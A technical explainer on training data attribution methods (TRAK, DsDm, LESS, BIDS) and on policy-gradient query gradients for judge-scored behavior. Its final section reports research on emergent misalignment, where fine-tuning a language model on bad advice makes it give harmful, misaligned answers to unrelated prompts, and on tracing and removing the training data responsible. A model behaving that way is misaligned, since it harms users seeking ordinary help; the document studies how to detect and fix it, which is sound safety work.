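However, each model needs its own mean gradient. The models have different parameters, so the same prompt has a different gradient in each. Each model also has its own random matrix P, so the coordinates of φ₁ don't correspond to those of φ₂.

Suppose two models each have a one-dimensional projection. Prompts A and B have projected gradients 2 and 4 in the first model, and 3 and −1 in the second. For some training example, the factor (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second. Leaving out the second bracket, the example scores (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 on prompt A and (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on prompt B, for an average of 1. The mean gradients are 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, which give the same score, (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Averaging the gradients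 and the factors separately across models before multiplying them would give a score of 0, because the factors would cancel.

Park and colleagues tried a related shortcut on the cat and dog photographs, averaging the dot products between gradients over all the models and then applying the influence formula once. This lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.120. The formula is linear in the query, so prompts can be combined before applying it, but it isn't linear in the quantities that differ between models.

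### Soft-thresholding breaks the identity

TRAK's last step is soft-thresholding, a nonlinear operation that sets scores between −λ and λ to zero and moves all other scores toward zero by a fixed amount λ. It is based on the assumption that each output depends on only a few training examples, so most small scores are noise. The table shows one training example's scores on three prompts, with λ = 0.5.

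| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 (average) |
| Threshold each score, then average | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Average, then threshold | – | – | – | 0 |

Averaging before thresholding removes an example that matters a great deal for only one prompt. A smaller λ would help, but thresholding is also harder to justify for a mean query. If each of 500 answers depends on its own small set of training examples, their average depends on all of those sets and may not be sparse.

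In practice, λ, the amount subtracted, also varies with the query. Park and colleagues chose it separately for each test example so that a fixed number of scores stayed nonzero, such as 1,000 for ImageNet.

Omitting soft-thresholding often does little harm. It improved the LDS for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have many classes, but not for the two tasks with only two classes. Omitting it is also the simplest way to keep the identity exact.

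Keeping the queries separate sometimes works better. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 1.56 million short passages and picked 50 facts it had learned from them. They took the 500 highest-scoring passages for each fact, 17,914 after removing repeats, and fine-tuned new models without them. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34%. Removing the passages that state the facts lowered it by only 12%, and removing passages chosen by a standard text-search method lowered it by 10%. Merging the 50 lists guarantees that each fact's top passages are included, which a single list from an averaged query would not.

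### DsDm: choosing training data by an average score

Engstrom and colleagues wanted to find the training set that would make a language model best at a given task. Their method, DsDm (dataset selection with datamodels), starts with a pool of candidate texts and a set of target examples from the task. They can't train a model on every possible training set, so they use linear datamodels to predict how well a model trained on each one would do the task.

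For a target example x, the predicted loss after training on the subset S is w_xᵀ1_S. Here w_x holds the datamodel's weights and 1_S has a 1 for every candidate in S and a 0 for every other candidate. The predicted average loss over n target examples is

(1/n) Σₓ w_xᵀ1_S = w̄ᵀ1_S,

where w̄ is the average of the n weight vectors. Since this is a sum of fixed contributions, one per candidate, the best subset of a given size consists of the candidates with the smallest entries in w̄. (If the datamodels predict log-odds instead of loss, it consists of those with the largest.)

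Engstrom and colleagues estimated the weights with TRAK, without soft-thresholding, so the identity holds exactly, and averaging the target gradients within each model gives the same w̄ as averaging the weight vectors. The pool was the English part of C4, a large collection of web text, cut into 216,948,746 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The target set for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, had 23,107 examples, so the separate weight vectors would contain about 5 trillion numbers. Four mean gradients, one per model, of 16,384 numbers each lead to the same selection.

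When the target covers several tasks, each task needs a weight. In one experiment, Engstrom and colleagues used an equal mix of SQuAD, the trivia game Jeopardy and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Jeopardy had 876 target examples and LAMBADA had 2,577, so a plain average over all the examples would have given SQuAD 87% of the weight. Averaging within each task first, and then across the three tasks, weights them equally.

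### How the selected data performed

The first experiments compared DsDm with random selection and with two methods that choose text resembling the target examples. One, which GPT-3's developers used, trains a classifier to tell target text from ordinary web text. The other, DSIR, matches the frequencies of short word sequences. Engstrom and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on each selection and tested them on questions they had not used to choose the data.

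DsDm improved performance on all four target tasks: SQuAD, Jeopardy, LAMBADA and a set of simple algorithm problems. Its models matched or beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected data with ten times as much compute. The text-similarity methods matched DsDm only on LAMBADA. On SQuAD and the algorithm problems, they did not consistently beat random selection.

The texts DsDm selected often looked nothing like the target task. For SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles, the text-similarity methods picked encyclopedic prose, while DsDm's choices included a furniture advertisement that posed a question and a garbled dictionary entry. The sequences DsDm ranked lowest often contained questions and answers too, but training on them gave worse results than training on random text, so a reader judging the rankings by eye would probably have trusted the wrong method.

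In the experiment with three equally weighted tasks, Engstrom and colleagues trained larger models and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on DsDm's selection did about as well on average as a model trained on random data with twice the compute. Most of the gain was on benchmarks similar to the targets. Accuracy on NewsQA, a reading-comprehension test, rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. The text-similarity methods did no better than random selection when given the same three targets, so the choice of targets alone does not explain the result.

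These experiments test whether the averaged scores are useful, but they don't show that the predicted losses were accurate. A linear datamodel, like summed influence scores, ignores interactions between training examples. Summed influence did worse than random selection in the instruction-data experiment by Heo and colleagues, so DsDm's success may not carry over to other kinds of data.

### Averaging over the tokens in a sequence

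TRAK needs one log-odds value per example, but a language model makes a separate prediction for every token. Engstrom and colleagues add up the log-odds over the sequence:

f(x; θ) = Σⱼ log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)),

where pⱼ is the probability of the correct token at position j, given the tokens before it. They call this a mean margin, although the formula is a sum. For the training sequences the difference doesn't matter, because all of them have the same length. For target examples of different lengths, a sum gives longer examples more weight in the average.

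As a further approximation, they replace the weight 1 − pᵢ with 1 − p̄ᵢ, where p̄ᵢ is the average probability of the correct token across sequence i. The true training gradient weights each token's log-odds gradient by that token's own 1 − pⱼ, so tokens that the model already predicts well contribute little. Suppose a sequence has two predicted tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and log-odds gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The correct weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the sequence pushes the parameters in the direction (0.1, 0.9). With the average probability of 0.5, the direction becomes (0.5, 0.5), which gives the easy token as much weight as the hard one. This approximation applies only to the training gradients, so it changes the scores but not how the queries are averaged.

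Almost all the compute also goes into training the models and processing the training data. Engstrom and colleagues trained four models with 125 million parameters, each on about 82 million sequences, and then computed the gradient of each of the 217 million candidate sequences in every model. They put the total at 1.2 billion forward and backward passes, about 73% of them for the candidate gradients. The roughly 30,000 target examples for all the tasks added almost nothing. Once the projected training gradients are stored, scoring a new target task takes little compute.

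### How much the approximations lose

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, compared TRAK's scores with the true effect of removing an example and retraining. Their main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples. They found that the Newton step adds little error, but the linear approximation has an error about as large as the effect it estimates. TRAK therefore doesn't reproduce the exact ranking of training examples, but it can still separate examples with a strong influence from those with a weak one.

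That separation depends on the size of the projection. Suppose the model has d parameters and each projected gradient has k entries. Projection multiplies the score by about k/d when the test point is identical to the training example, and by about √(k/d) when the two are unrelated. If k is 1% of d, strong scores fall to a hundredth of their size and weak ones to a tenth, so the ratio between them shrinks tenfold.

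In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th-percentile score among identical pairs by the 95th-percentile score among unrelated pairs. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects, 1.42 with k = 150, 0.89 with k = 50 and 0.42 with k = 20. DsDm's k was only about 0.013% of the model's parameter count, compared with at least 10% in the simulation. The retraining results suggest that enough of the signal survived anyway, perhaps in part because DsDm averaged over four models with independent projections.

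If the weak scores vary in sign independently from prompt to prompt, averaging over 100 prompts shrinks them to about a tenth of their usual size. An example with a strong influence on all 100 prompts keeps its full score, so it stands out ten times more than it would for one prompt. But if an example strongly influences only one of the prompts, its score falls to a hundredth and it stands out ten times less.

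The standard justification for random projection also has a gap. Park and colleagues rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves the dot products between vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that TRAK also inverts a matrix after projecting, and the lemma doesn't cover that. They prove that without damping, the projected scores match the unprojected ones in general only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which for a large network may be close to the number of training examples. With damping λ, the k required for a given accuracy depends not on the rank but on the effective dimension

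Σⱼ λⱼ / (λⱼ + λ),

where the λⱼ are the matrix's eigenvalues. This roughly counts the directions in which the curvature exceeds the damping, and it can be far smaller than the rank. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a k of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough. TRAK's formula has no damping, so the more favorable result doesn't apply to it.

A larger k isn't always better. Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose with k up to a point and then fell, possibly because a small projection has some of the same stabilizing effect as damping. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that the damping that kept projected scores closest to unprojected ones usually didn't give the best LDS.

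They also describe an error that comes from the query. When the curvature matrix is built from the training gradients, part of a new prompt's gradient may lie outside their span. This part adds nothing to the exact score, but after projection it can overlap with the training gradients and add noise. The bound on this noise is proportional to the length of that part. If these parts point in different directions for different prompts, they partly cancel in the mean gradient, so a mean query should have less of this error than a typical single prompt.

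### From small models to large ones

DsDm computed its scores on models with 125 million parameters and used them to choose data for models ten times as large. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether attributions carry over from small models to larger ones. They computed TRAK scores on image classifiers of many sizes and measured how well each model's scores predicted the outputs of the largest model. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 across all the smaller models, including some with a thousandth of the parameters. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for models more than 1,000 times smaller. Since even the highest LDS is low, a more accurate method might lose more accuracy when its scores come from a smaller model.

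For language models, they trained small and large versions on ten different datasets and checked whether the same datasets led to low losses in both. On most tests, the average losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model, though the smaller model used 175 times less compute. The match was weaker on SQuAD and the trivia test TriviaQA, especially for the smallest model, which had 40 million parameters. On individual SQuAD questions, the losses of the 57-million-parameter model often did not track those of the large one. A behavior rate is an average over prompts, so it may carry over between model sizes better than the result for any one prompt.

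Khaddaj and colleagues also repeated DsDm's selection for SQuAD and LAMBADA, using scores from models with 125 to 760 million parameters to choose data for the largest. Every selection clearly beat random data. The benefit began to shrink only when the smaller model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the largest model's.

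## LESS: averaging within subtasks, then taking the maximum

Whereas DsDm combines all its target examples into one average, LESS (Low-rank gradiEnt Similarity Search) averages only within groups of similar examples, called subtasks, and then gives each training candidate its highest score on any subtask. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) developed LESS for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on instructions paired with good responses. The user supplies a few examples of a skill, and LESS searches a large instruction dataset for candidates that should lower the loss on those examples. Selection matters because training on all the available data can make a model worse at particular skills (Princeton University, *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, 2024).

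### The effect of one training step

LESS estimates what a single training step does to the validation loss. If a step on candidate z moves the parameters from θ to θ − η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate, the loss on a validation example z′ changes by about

−η ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ∇ℓ(z).

A positive dot product therefore means that training on z lowers the loss on z′. The measurement function is minus the validation loss, and there is no curvature matrix. Adding up these effects over training gives a score for the whole run, an idea that Xia and colleagues take from TracIn, a 2020 method. They point out that such a score can only be used to answer "what if" questions about one step at a time. Unlike the influence formula, it does not estimate the result of retraining without z.

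LESS does not invert a Hessian, so averaging the queries saves no IHVPs, only dot products in the similarity search. On one GPU, computing the gradients of all the candidates took 48 hours, while scoring and selecting them took less than a minute, so averaging matters in LESS mainly for its effect on the ranking.

### From gradients to a ranked list

The method has seven steps:

1. Train the model on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs (passes through the data), and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
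2. At each checkpoint, compute a training vector for every candidate, adjusted for the Adam optimizer.
3. Reduce the training vectors and the validation gradients to 8,192 dimensions by random projection.
4. At each checkpoint, average the validation gradients within each subtask.
5. Take the cosine similarity between each training vector and each subtask's mean gradient.
6. Add the cosines over the four checkpoints, weighted by the average learning rate in each epoch.
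7. Give each candidate its highest total on any subtask, and keep the top 5%.

If tᵢ(z) is the training vector of candidate z at checkpoint i, q̄ᵢⱼ is the mean validation gradient of subtask j, and ηᵢ is the learning rate, the final score is

maxⱼ Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(q̄ᵢⱼ, tᵢ(z)).

The warmup run uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For Llama-2-7B, these matrices have 135 million parameters, about 2% of the model. The warmup is necessary because gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning. When Xia and colleagues used gradients from the original model instead, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 49.3 to 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random selection. With one warmup checkpoint instead of four, the average was 47.8.

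LESS adjusts the training gradients for Adam because Adam moves the parameters in the direction −m/√(v + ε) rather than along the plain gradient. Here m is a running average of past gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant. To get a candidate's training vector, LESS adds the candidate's gradient to the averages from the warmup and computes m/√(v + ε). It leaves the validation gradients plain because they measure the slope of the loss and never update the model.

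Cosine similarity corrects for response length. The loss on a response is an average over its tokens, and long responses tend to have smaller gradients, perhaps because differences between tokens partly cancel. Dot products therefore favor short responses. For the BBH benchmark, the responses LESS selected averaged 19 tokens with dot products and 101 with cosine similarity, compared with 105 in a random sample.

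### Testing each step for linearity

| Step | Effect on averaging the queries |
|---|---|
| Keep only the LoRA parameters | None, because it is linear |
| Random projection | None, because it is linear |
| Adam adjustment | None, because it applies only to training gradients |
| Divide by the training vector's length | None, for the same reason |
| Divide by the mean query's length | Same ranking within one subtask and checkpoint, but different weights across them |
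| Divide each query by its own length before averaging | Changes the direction of the mean |
| Weighted sum over checkpoints | None, if each checkpoint has its own mean query |
| Maximum over subtasks | Requires a separate score for each subtask |

Dividing by the mean query's length affects the ranking once LESS adds scores over checkpoints. Suppose one candidate has cosines of 0.1 and 0.9 with the mean queries at two checkpoints, another has 0.3 at both, and the learning rates are equal. The cosines add up to 1.0 and 0.6, so the first candidate ranks higher. But if the mean queries have lengths 10 and 1, multiplying the cosines by these lengths gives totals of 1.9 and 3.3, so the second candidate ranks higher. The sum of cosines does not reflect how much more sensitive the validation loss was at the first checkpoint.

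Something similar happens between subtasks. Without the division, a subtask with large gradients would tend to supply most of the maximum scores.

The order of normalizing and averaging matters even with one subtask and one checkpoint. For example, two validation examples with gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1) have a mean gradient of (5, 0.5). The last column of the table treats each example as its own subtask.

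| Training vector | Average of the two cosines | Cosine with the mean gradient | Maximum of the two cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.995 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.0995 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.707 | 0.774 | 0.707 |

The average of the cosines ranks (1, 1) first, while the mean gradient ranks (1, 0) first. The maximum ranks (1, 1) last, although (1, 1) is the only candidate that helps with both examples.

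The mean gradient correctly ranks equally long steps by how fast they lower the average loss. A small step along (1, 0) lowers it ten times as fast as an equal step along (0, 1), and the scores of 0.995 and 0.0995 have the same ratio. The average of cosines instead counts every example equally, regardless of how large its gradient is. That might be preferable if the first gradient is large only because the answer is short.

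### The released code averages cosines

The paper's formula averages the validation gradients and then normalizes the mean, but the code released by Princeton NLP never computes a mean gradient. Its selection script takes the dot product of every stored training vector with every stored validation gradient, adds these over the checkpoints, averages them within each subtask, and takes the maximum across subtasks. The script does not divide by length, but a separate script for unnormalized gradients loads different files, which implies that the default files hold gradients already scaled to length one. The result is therefore an average of cosines, as in the second column of the table above.

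One query per subtask and checkpoint would reproduce the code's scores exactly if that query is the mean of the normalized gradients. This mean usually has length below one, and the code does not rescale it. For example, five unit vectors at right angles to each other have a mean of length 0.447, so no candidate's average cosine with them can exceed 0.447. If the five vectors are identical, the limit is 1. The code's maximum therefore favors subtasks whose examples have similar gradients, while the paper's formula gives every subtask the same limit.

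This difference could affect MMLU, which has five validation examples per subtask, and BBH, which has three, but not TydiQA, which has only one.

The number of BBH subtasks also differs between the paper and the code. The paper's table lists 23 subtasks, with 69 examples in total, but the script uses 27. Since 69 examples do not divide evenly into 27 groups, the script would fail on the dataset the paper describes.

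For a behavior rate, a better option than either version is to normalize only the training vectors. This would correct for response length, and a plain dot product with the mean query gradient would still preserve the averaging identity. Xia and colleagues' comparison does not test this option. Their script for unnormalized gradients skips normalization on both the training and validation sides, so the benefit they found from normalizing could come from either side.

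### What LESS selected and how well it worked

For each benchmark, Xia and colleagues selected separately from about 270,000 examples in four instruction datasets. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, TydiQA has questions in nine languages to be answered from a given passage, and BBH has difficult reasoning problems. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Benchmark | Subtasks | Validation examples | Random 5% | 5% chosen by dot products | 5% chosen by LESS | All data |
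|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 285 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 9 | 9 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 23 | 69 | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

LESS also did better than BM25, a standard word-matching method, which scored 47.6, 52.7 and 39.8. Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Llama-2-13B and with Mistral-7B. LESS beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 points across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and it beat training on all the data in five of them.

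Some of this advantage may come from avoiding harmful data. On MMLU, Llama-2-13B scored 55.3 before any instruction tuning, 54.0 after training on LESS's selection, and 53.4 after training on random data. Mistral-7B scored 62.4, 61.8 and 60.0 in the same three conditions.

Data selected with Llama-2-7B also beat random selection in all six cases when used to train the other two models. But when Xia and colleagues used three small Pythia models to choose TydiQA data for Llama-2-7B, the scores ranged from 48.7 to 53.0, compared with 52.7 for random data.

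### Why take a maximum?

Xia and colleagues wanted candidates that could improve performance on any one of the subtasks. As with the factual questions that Ruis and colleagues studied, a single mean over all subtasks would give a low score to a candidate that helps with only one. Taking the maximum keeps the candidate's full score on that subtask.

However, a global mean is closer to what the benchmark measures, since the MMLU result is an average over the 57 subjects. If the effects of training examples simply added up, the candidates with the highest average effect would be the best choice for that result, as in DsDm. The case for the maximum therefore depends on effects not simply adding up. For example, many candidates that each help a little may all teach the same thing. The ablations in LESS vary the warmup, the optimizer adjustment, the number of checkpoints, the projection size and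 the normalization, but not the maximum, so they don't show whether it works better than a mean.

Taking the maximum also ignores any harm a candidate does to other subtasks. A candidate that scores 0.5 on one subtask and −0.5 on all the others gets a final score of 0.5. This would be misleading when looking for the causes of a behavior rate, because such a candidate probably lowers the rate overall.

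### When one task takes over

A high maximum also doesn't guarantee that every subtask gets some of the selected data. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested LESS on seven benchmarks covering coding, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and following instructions. They treated each benchmark as a subtask, gave each the same number of validation examples, and made a single selection for Llama-3-8B from the UltraInteract dataset.

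LESS beat random selection on average when choosing 5% of the data, but did worse at 10% and 15%. On BBH it was 2 to 3 points below random selection at all three sizes. Many of the selected examples had their highest influence on MMLU, yet MMLU accuracy was no better than with random data at the two larger sizes.

The cause was a difference in scale. Candidates had much higher average influence on MMLU than on BBH, although UltraInteract's content is closer to BBH. If every candidate scores between 0.3 and 0.4 on one task and between 0 and 0.3 on another, the maximum always comes from the first task, so the second has no effect on the selection. Cosine similarity doesn't prevent this, because it removes differences in gradient length but not differences in how closely the candidates' gradients align with each task in general. Xia and colleagues found a hint of the problem in the original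 experiments, where no candidate had negative similarity to the MMLU examples, but some did for TydiQA and BBH.

Dai and colleagues' alternative, BIDS, first standardizes the scores for each validation example. If Aᵢⱼ is the score of candidate i on example j, BIDS replaces it with

(Aᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ,

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of all the candidates' scores on that example. It then selects candidates one at a time. At each step it compares every remaining candidate's standardized scores with the average scores of those already selected, and picks the candidate with the largest advantage on any single validation example. Once the selection contains many examples that help with MMLU, another one has less to add.

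| Share of data selected | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

A model trained on the 15% of the data chosen by BIDS for four epochs instead of one scored 47.1, slightly above the scores from training on the full dataset, which were 46.9 with one epoch and 46.7 with four.

Selecting candidates one at a time requires separate scores for every validation example, but the standardization alone can be done with a mean query. Subtracting μⱼ shifts every candidate's score on example j by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a ranking by average score. Dividing the scores by σⱼ is the same as dividing example j's query gradient by σⱼ before averaging. Scoring a random sample of candidates against each prompt could provide the values of σⱼ. The weighted mean would then keep a few prompts with widely spread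 scores from dominating the ranking, but as with other reweighting, it would no longer be the gradient of the behavior rate.

### Similar answers or similar skills?

Xia and colleagues concluded that LESS finds examples requiring the same kind of reasoning as the target. For a question about a passage in Bengali, LESS ranked an English question about a passage highest, while BM25 and a method based on the model's internal representations selected Bengali text from unrelated tasks. But the English example also had a similar answer format, so it can't show which similarity led LESS to select it.

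Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, four lettered options, and JSON, then computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of examples from different datasets. Noise in individual gradients pulls these cosines toward zero, so they divided the average similarity between datasets A and B by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average similarities within each dataset.

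Different benchmarks in the same answer format had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. The same benchmark in two very different formats had a similarity of about zero, even though the questions were identical. This pattern held across eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining onward.

The selections that Xia and colleagues released fit this pattern. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the candidate pool, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the BBH selection, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the TydiQA selection. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on the right format can raise a benchmark score. Their results challenge only the explanation for LESS's gains.

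Averaging over more prompts would not fix this, and could make it worse. Suppose each query gradient is the sum of a part that all the prompts share and a random part three times as long, at right angles to it. A single query has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared part, while the mean of 100 queries has a cosine of about 0.96. If the shared part mostly reflects the answer format, the mean query will mostly retrieve training examples in that format. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that searched for data with gradients similar to those of harmful examples and found lists, bullet points and math questions.

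It should help here to subtract the mean gradient of harmless answers in the same format from the mean gradient of the harmful ones, as a similar contrast helped with the grammatical sentence pairs.

The wording of the validation prompts also affects which examples LESS selects. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) made five versions of each validation set, changing the wording or formatting but not the content. They ran LESS on each version and measured the overlap between selections, dividing the number of examples in both selections by the number in either. For Llama-2-7B, the overlap averaged 48% over five benchmarks and was only 23% on HellaSwag. For Qwen3-4B, it averaged 40%, with a low of 13% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Two random selections of 5% of the training data would overlap by about 2.6%, so the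 rankings were far from arbitrary, but small changes in wording still replaced a large part of each selection.

Gu and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by using gradients from only one layer, choosing one where the gradients were large but changed little between versions. The best layers were near the middle of each model. The researchers also combined the gradient ranking with a ranking by similarity of meaning. The average overlap rose to 58% for Llama-2-7B and 49% for Qwen3-4B, although the overlap for Qwen3-4B on TydiQA fell from 63% to 50%. Choosing a layer is a linear step, so this part of the method works with a mean query. One could also write each prompt in several ways and average the gradients of all the versions, so that the effects of particular wordings partly cancel.

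## Behavior scored by a judge: the emergent misalignment experiments

DsDm and LESS both start from target examples with known answers, so they can measure the model's predictions on those answers. Open-ended behavior has no such answers. If someone asks a model how to make money quickly, countless replies would be harmful, and the behavior rate depends on their total probability. Researchers usually estimate this rate by sampling replies and having a second language model, the judge, decide whether each one is harmful.

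The judge's verdict has no useful gradient because it depends only on the text of the reply, which stays fixed when the parameters change slightly. The probability of writing that text does change, and the policy-gradient identity, a formula from reinforcement learning, uses such probabilities to turn sampled replies and their verdicts into a query gradient. Researchers have applied it to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

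### The policy-gradient identity

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes completion y. Let R(y) be 1 if the judge finds the behavior in y and 0 if not. The behavior rate on this prompt is

p = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible completions y.

Only π depends on the parameters, so

∇p = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).

There are far too many possible completions to compute this sum directly. However, the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), which means that ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives

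∇p = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

The gradient of the behavior rate is therefore the expected product of the verdict and the gradient of the completion's log-probability. To estimate it, one samples completions from the model, multiplies each completion's log-probability gradient by its verdict, and averages the results. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, trace this method to REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992.

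The completions must be sampled from the same model that is used to compute the gradients. The sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens, must also match the one used for the log-probabilities. The identity is used only to compute the query gradient, so no reinforcement learning is needed, and the training examples can come from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Subtracting the mean verdict

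The probabilities of all completions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = 0.

Subtracting a constant b from every verdict therefore leaves the expected value unchanged:

∇p = E[(R(y) − b) ∇log π(y)].

The usual choice for b is the mean verdict on the prompt's sampled completions. This isn't quite a constant, since each completion contributes to the mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting this mean gives (G − 1)/G times what subtracting the mean verdict on the other completions would give, where G is the number of completions per prompt. With ten completions for every prompt, all the expected gradients shrink to 90% of their true size, which doesn't affect the ranking of training examples.

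Suppose 3 of 10 completions for a prompt show the behavior. The mean verdict is 0.3, so these three each get a weight of 0.7 and the other seven each get −0.3. The last column gives made-up gradients for a model with two parameters.

| Completions | Number | Verdict | Weight | Average log-probability gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the behavior | 3 | 1 | +0.7 | (5, 2) |
| Do not show it | 7 | 0 | −0.3 | (−1, 2) |

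The query gradient for this prompt is

[3 × 0.7 × (5, 2) − 7 × 0.3 × (−1, 2)] / 10 = 0.21 × (6, 0) = (1.26, 0).

The result is proportional to the difference between the two average gradients, so the second coordinate, which they share, cancels. Without the subtraction, the result would be 0.3 × (5, 2) = (1.5, 0.6). The subtraction removes some of the noise that arises because the log-probability gradients of only ten completions don't average to zero. In a very large sample they would, and the subtraction would make no difference.

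If all ten completions get the same verdict, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. This happens with probability

p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰,

which is 0.3% for a behavior rate of 45% but 60% for a rate of 5%. In a dataset of 215,608 math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong 44% of the time.

These unanimous groups don't bias the estimate, because the groups with mixed verdicts make up for them on average. But they make the query gradient noisy when the behavior is rare. If each of 500 prompts has a behavior rate of 1%, only about 48 will have mixed verdicts among ten completions, and the query gradient will depend entirely on those.

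### Dividing by the standard deviation changes the measurement

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm for training language models to reason, also subtracts the mean reward of each group of completions, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example above, the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46, so the weights become 1.53 and −0.65.

The divisor differs from prompt to prompt, so the average is no longer the gradient of the behavior rate. Davis and Recht show that with many completions per prompt, it is instead the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the behavior rate on a prompt. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a rate of 50% and 4.6 at a rate of 5%. A training example that raises the rate by one percentage point therefore counts more than twice as much on a prompt with a 5% rate as on one with a 50%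 rate.

The difference is smaller with fewer completions. According to Bay and Yearick, groups of eight give on average 93% of the large-group gradient at a rate of 50%, but only 54% at a rate of 5%, where many groups are unanimous. The weights are then about 1.9 and 2.5. With GRPO's division, the number of completions sampled therefore changes what the query measures.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias in GRPO, along with another that comes from dividing each completion's gradient by its length. If one misaligned completion has 50 tokens and another has 200, dividing by length gives each token of the longer one a quarter of the weight. The paper proposes a version without either division, Dr. GRPO (GRPO Done Right). It also reports that all five open-source implementations it examined of PPO, a related algorithm, divide by length, although PPO's formula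 doesn't. It's worth checking for this division when adapting existing training code to compute a query gradient.

Bergson uses the Dr. GRPO loss when the user supplies a column of judge scores, so the average query gradient estimates the gradient of the mean score, up to a constant factor.

### From data selection to emergent misalignment

*NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses policy gradients to choose training data. LESS selects data to lower the loss on reference answers, which doesn't always improve performance. For example, a program can pass all its tests without resembling the reference solution. NICE instead estimates how each training example affects the evaluation score. It can also work without reference answers if something else, such as a reward model, can score the completions.

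Wang and colleagues report that NICE outperformed selection methods based on loss in a range of settings. Models trained on its selections often did better than models trained on the full dataset.

The same approach can find the causes of unwanted behavior. Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Jaburi and colleagues used judge scores and Bergson to find the training data behind emergent misalignment. Removing that data reduced misalignment at least as much as removing the data flagged by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

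### Tracing misalignment to bad advice

Paulo and colleagues studied this in more detail, using three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. For each dataset, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight language model, on 5,900 examples for one epoch, using LoRA. All the examples contain bad advice, so the researchers asked whether some cause more misalignment than others.

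Most of the 44 test prompts are unrelated to the training topic. The prompts include requests for everyday advice ("hey I feel bored"), questions about the model's views (such as what it would do as ruler of the world), and descriptions of dangers such as a pan of burning oil. The judge, Qwen 3 32B, rated each of the ten completions per prompt from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and Paulo and colleagues counted scores below 3 as misaligned. Fine-tuning on career advice raised the share of misaligned answers from less than 5% to about 45%.

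Paulo and colleagues built the query from the same 44 prompts. They subtracted each prompt's mean score from the scores of its ten completions and weighted the completions' gradients by the differences. This weighting largely cancels features that all the answers share, such as being in English. Paulo and colleagues then computed influence scores with EK-FAC and, for comparison, ranked the examples by plain cosine similarity between gradients.

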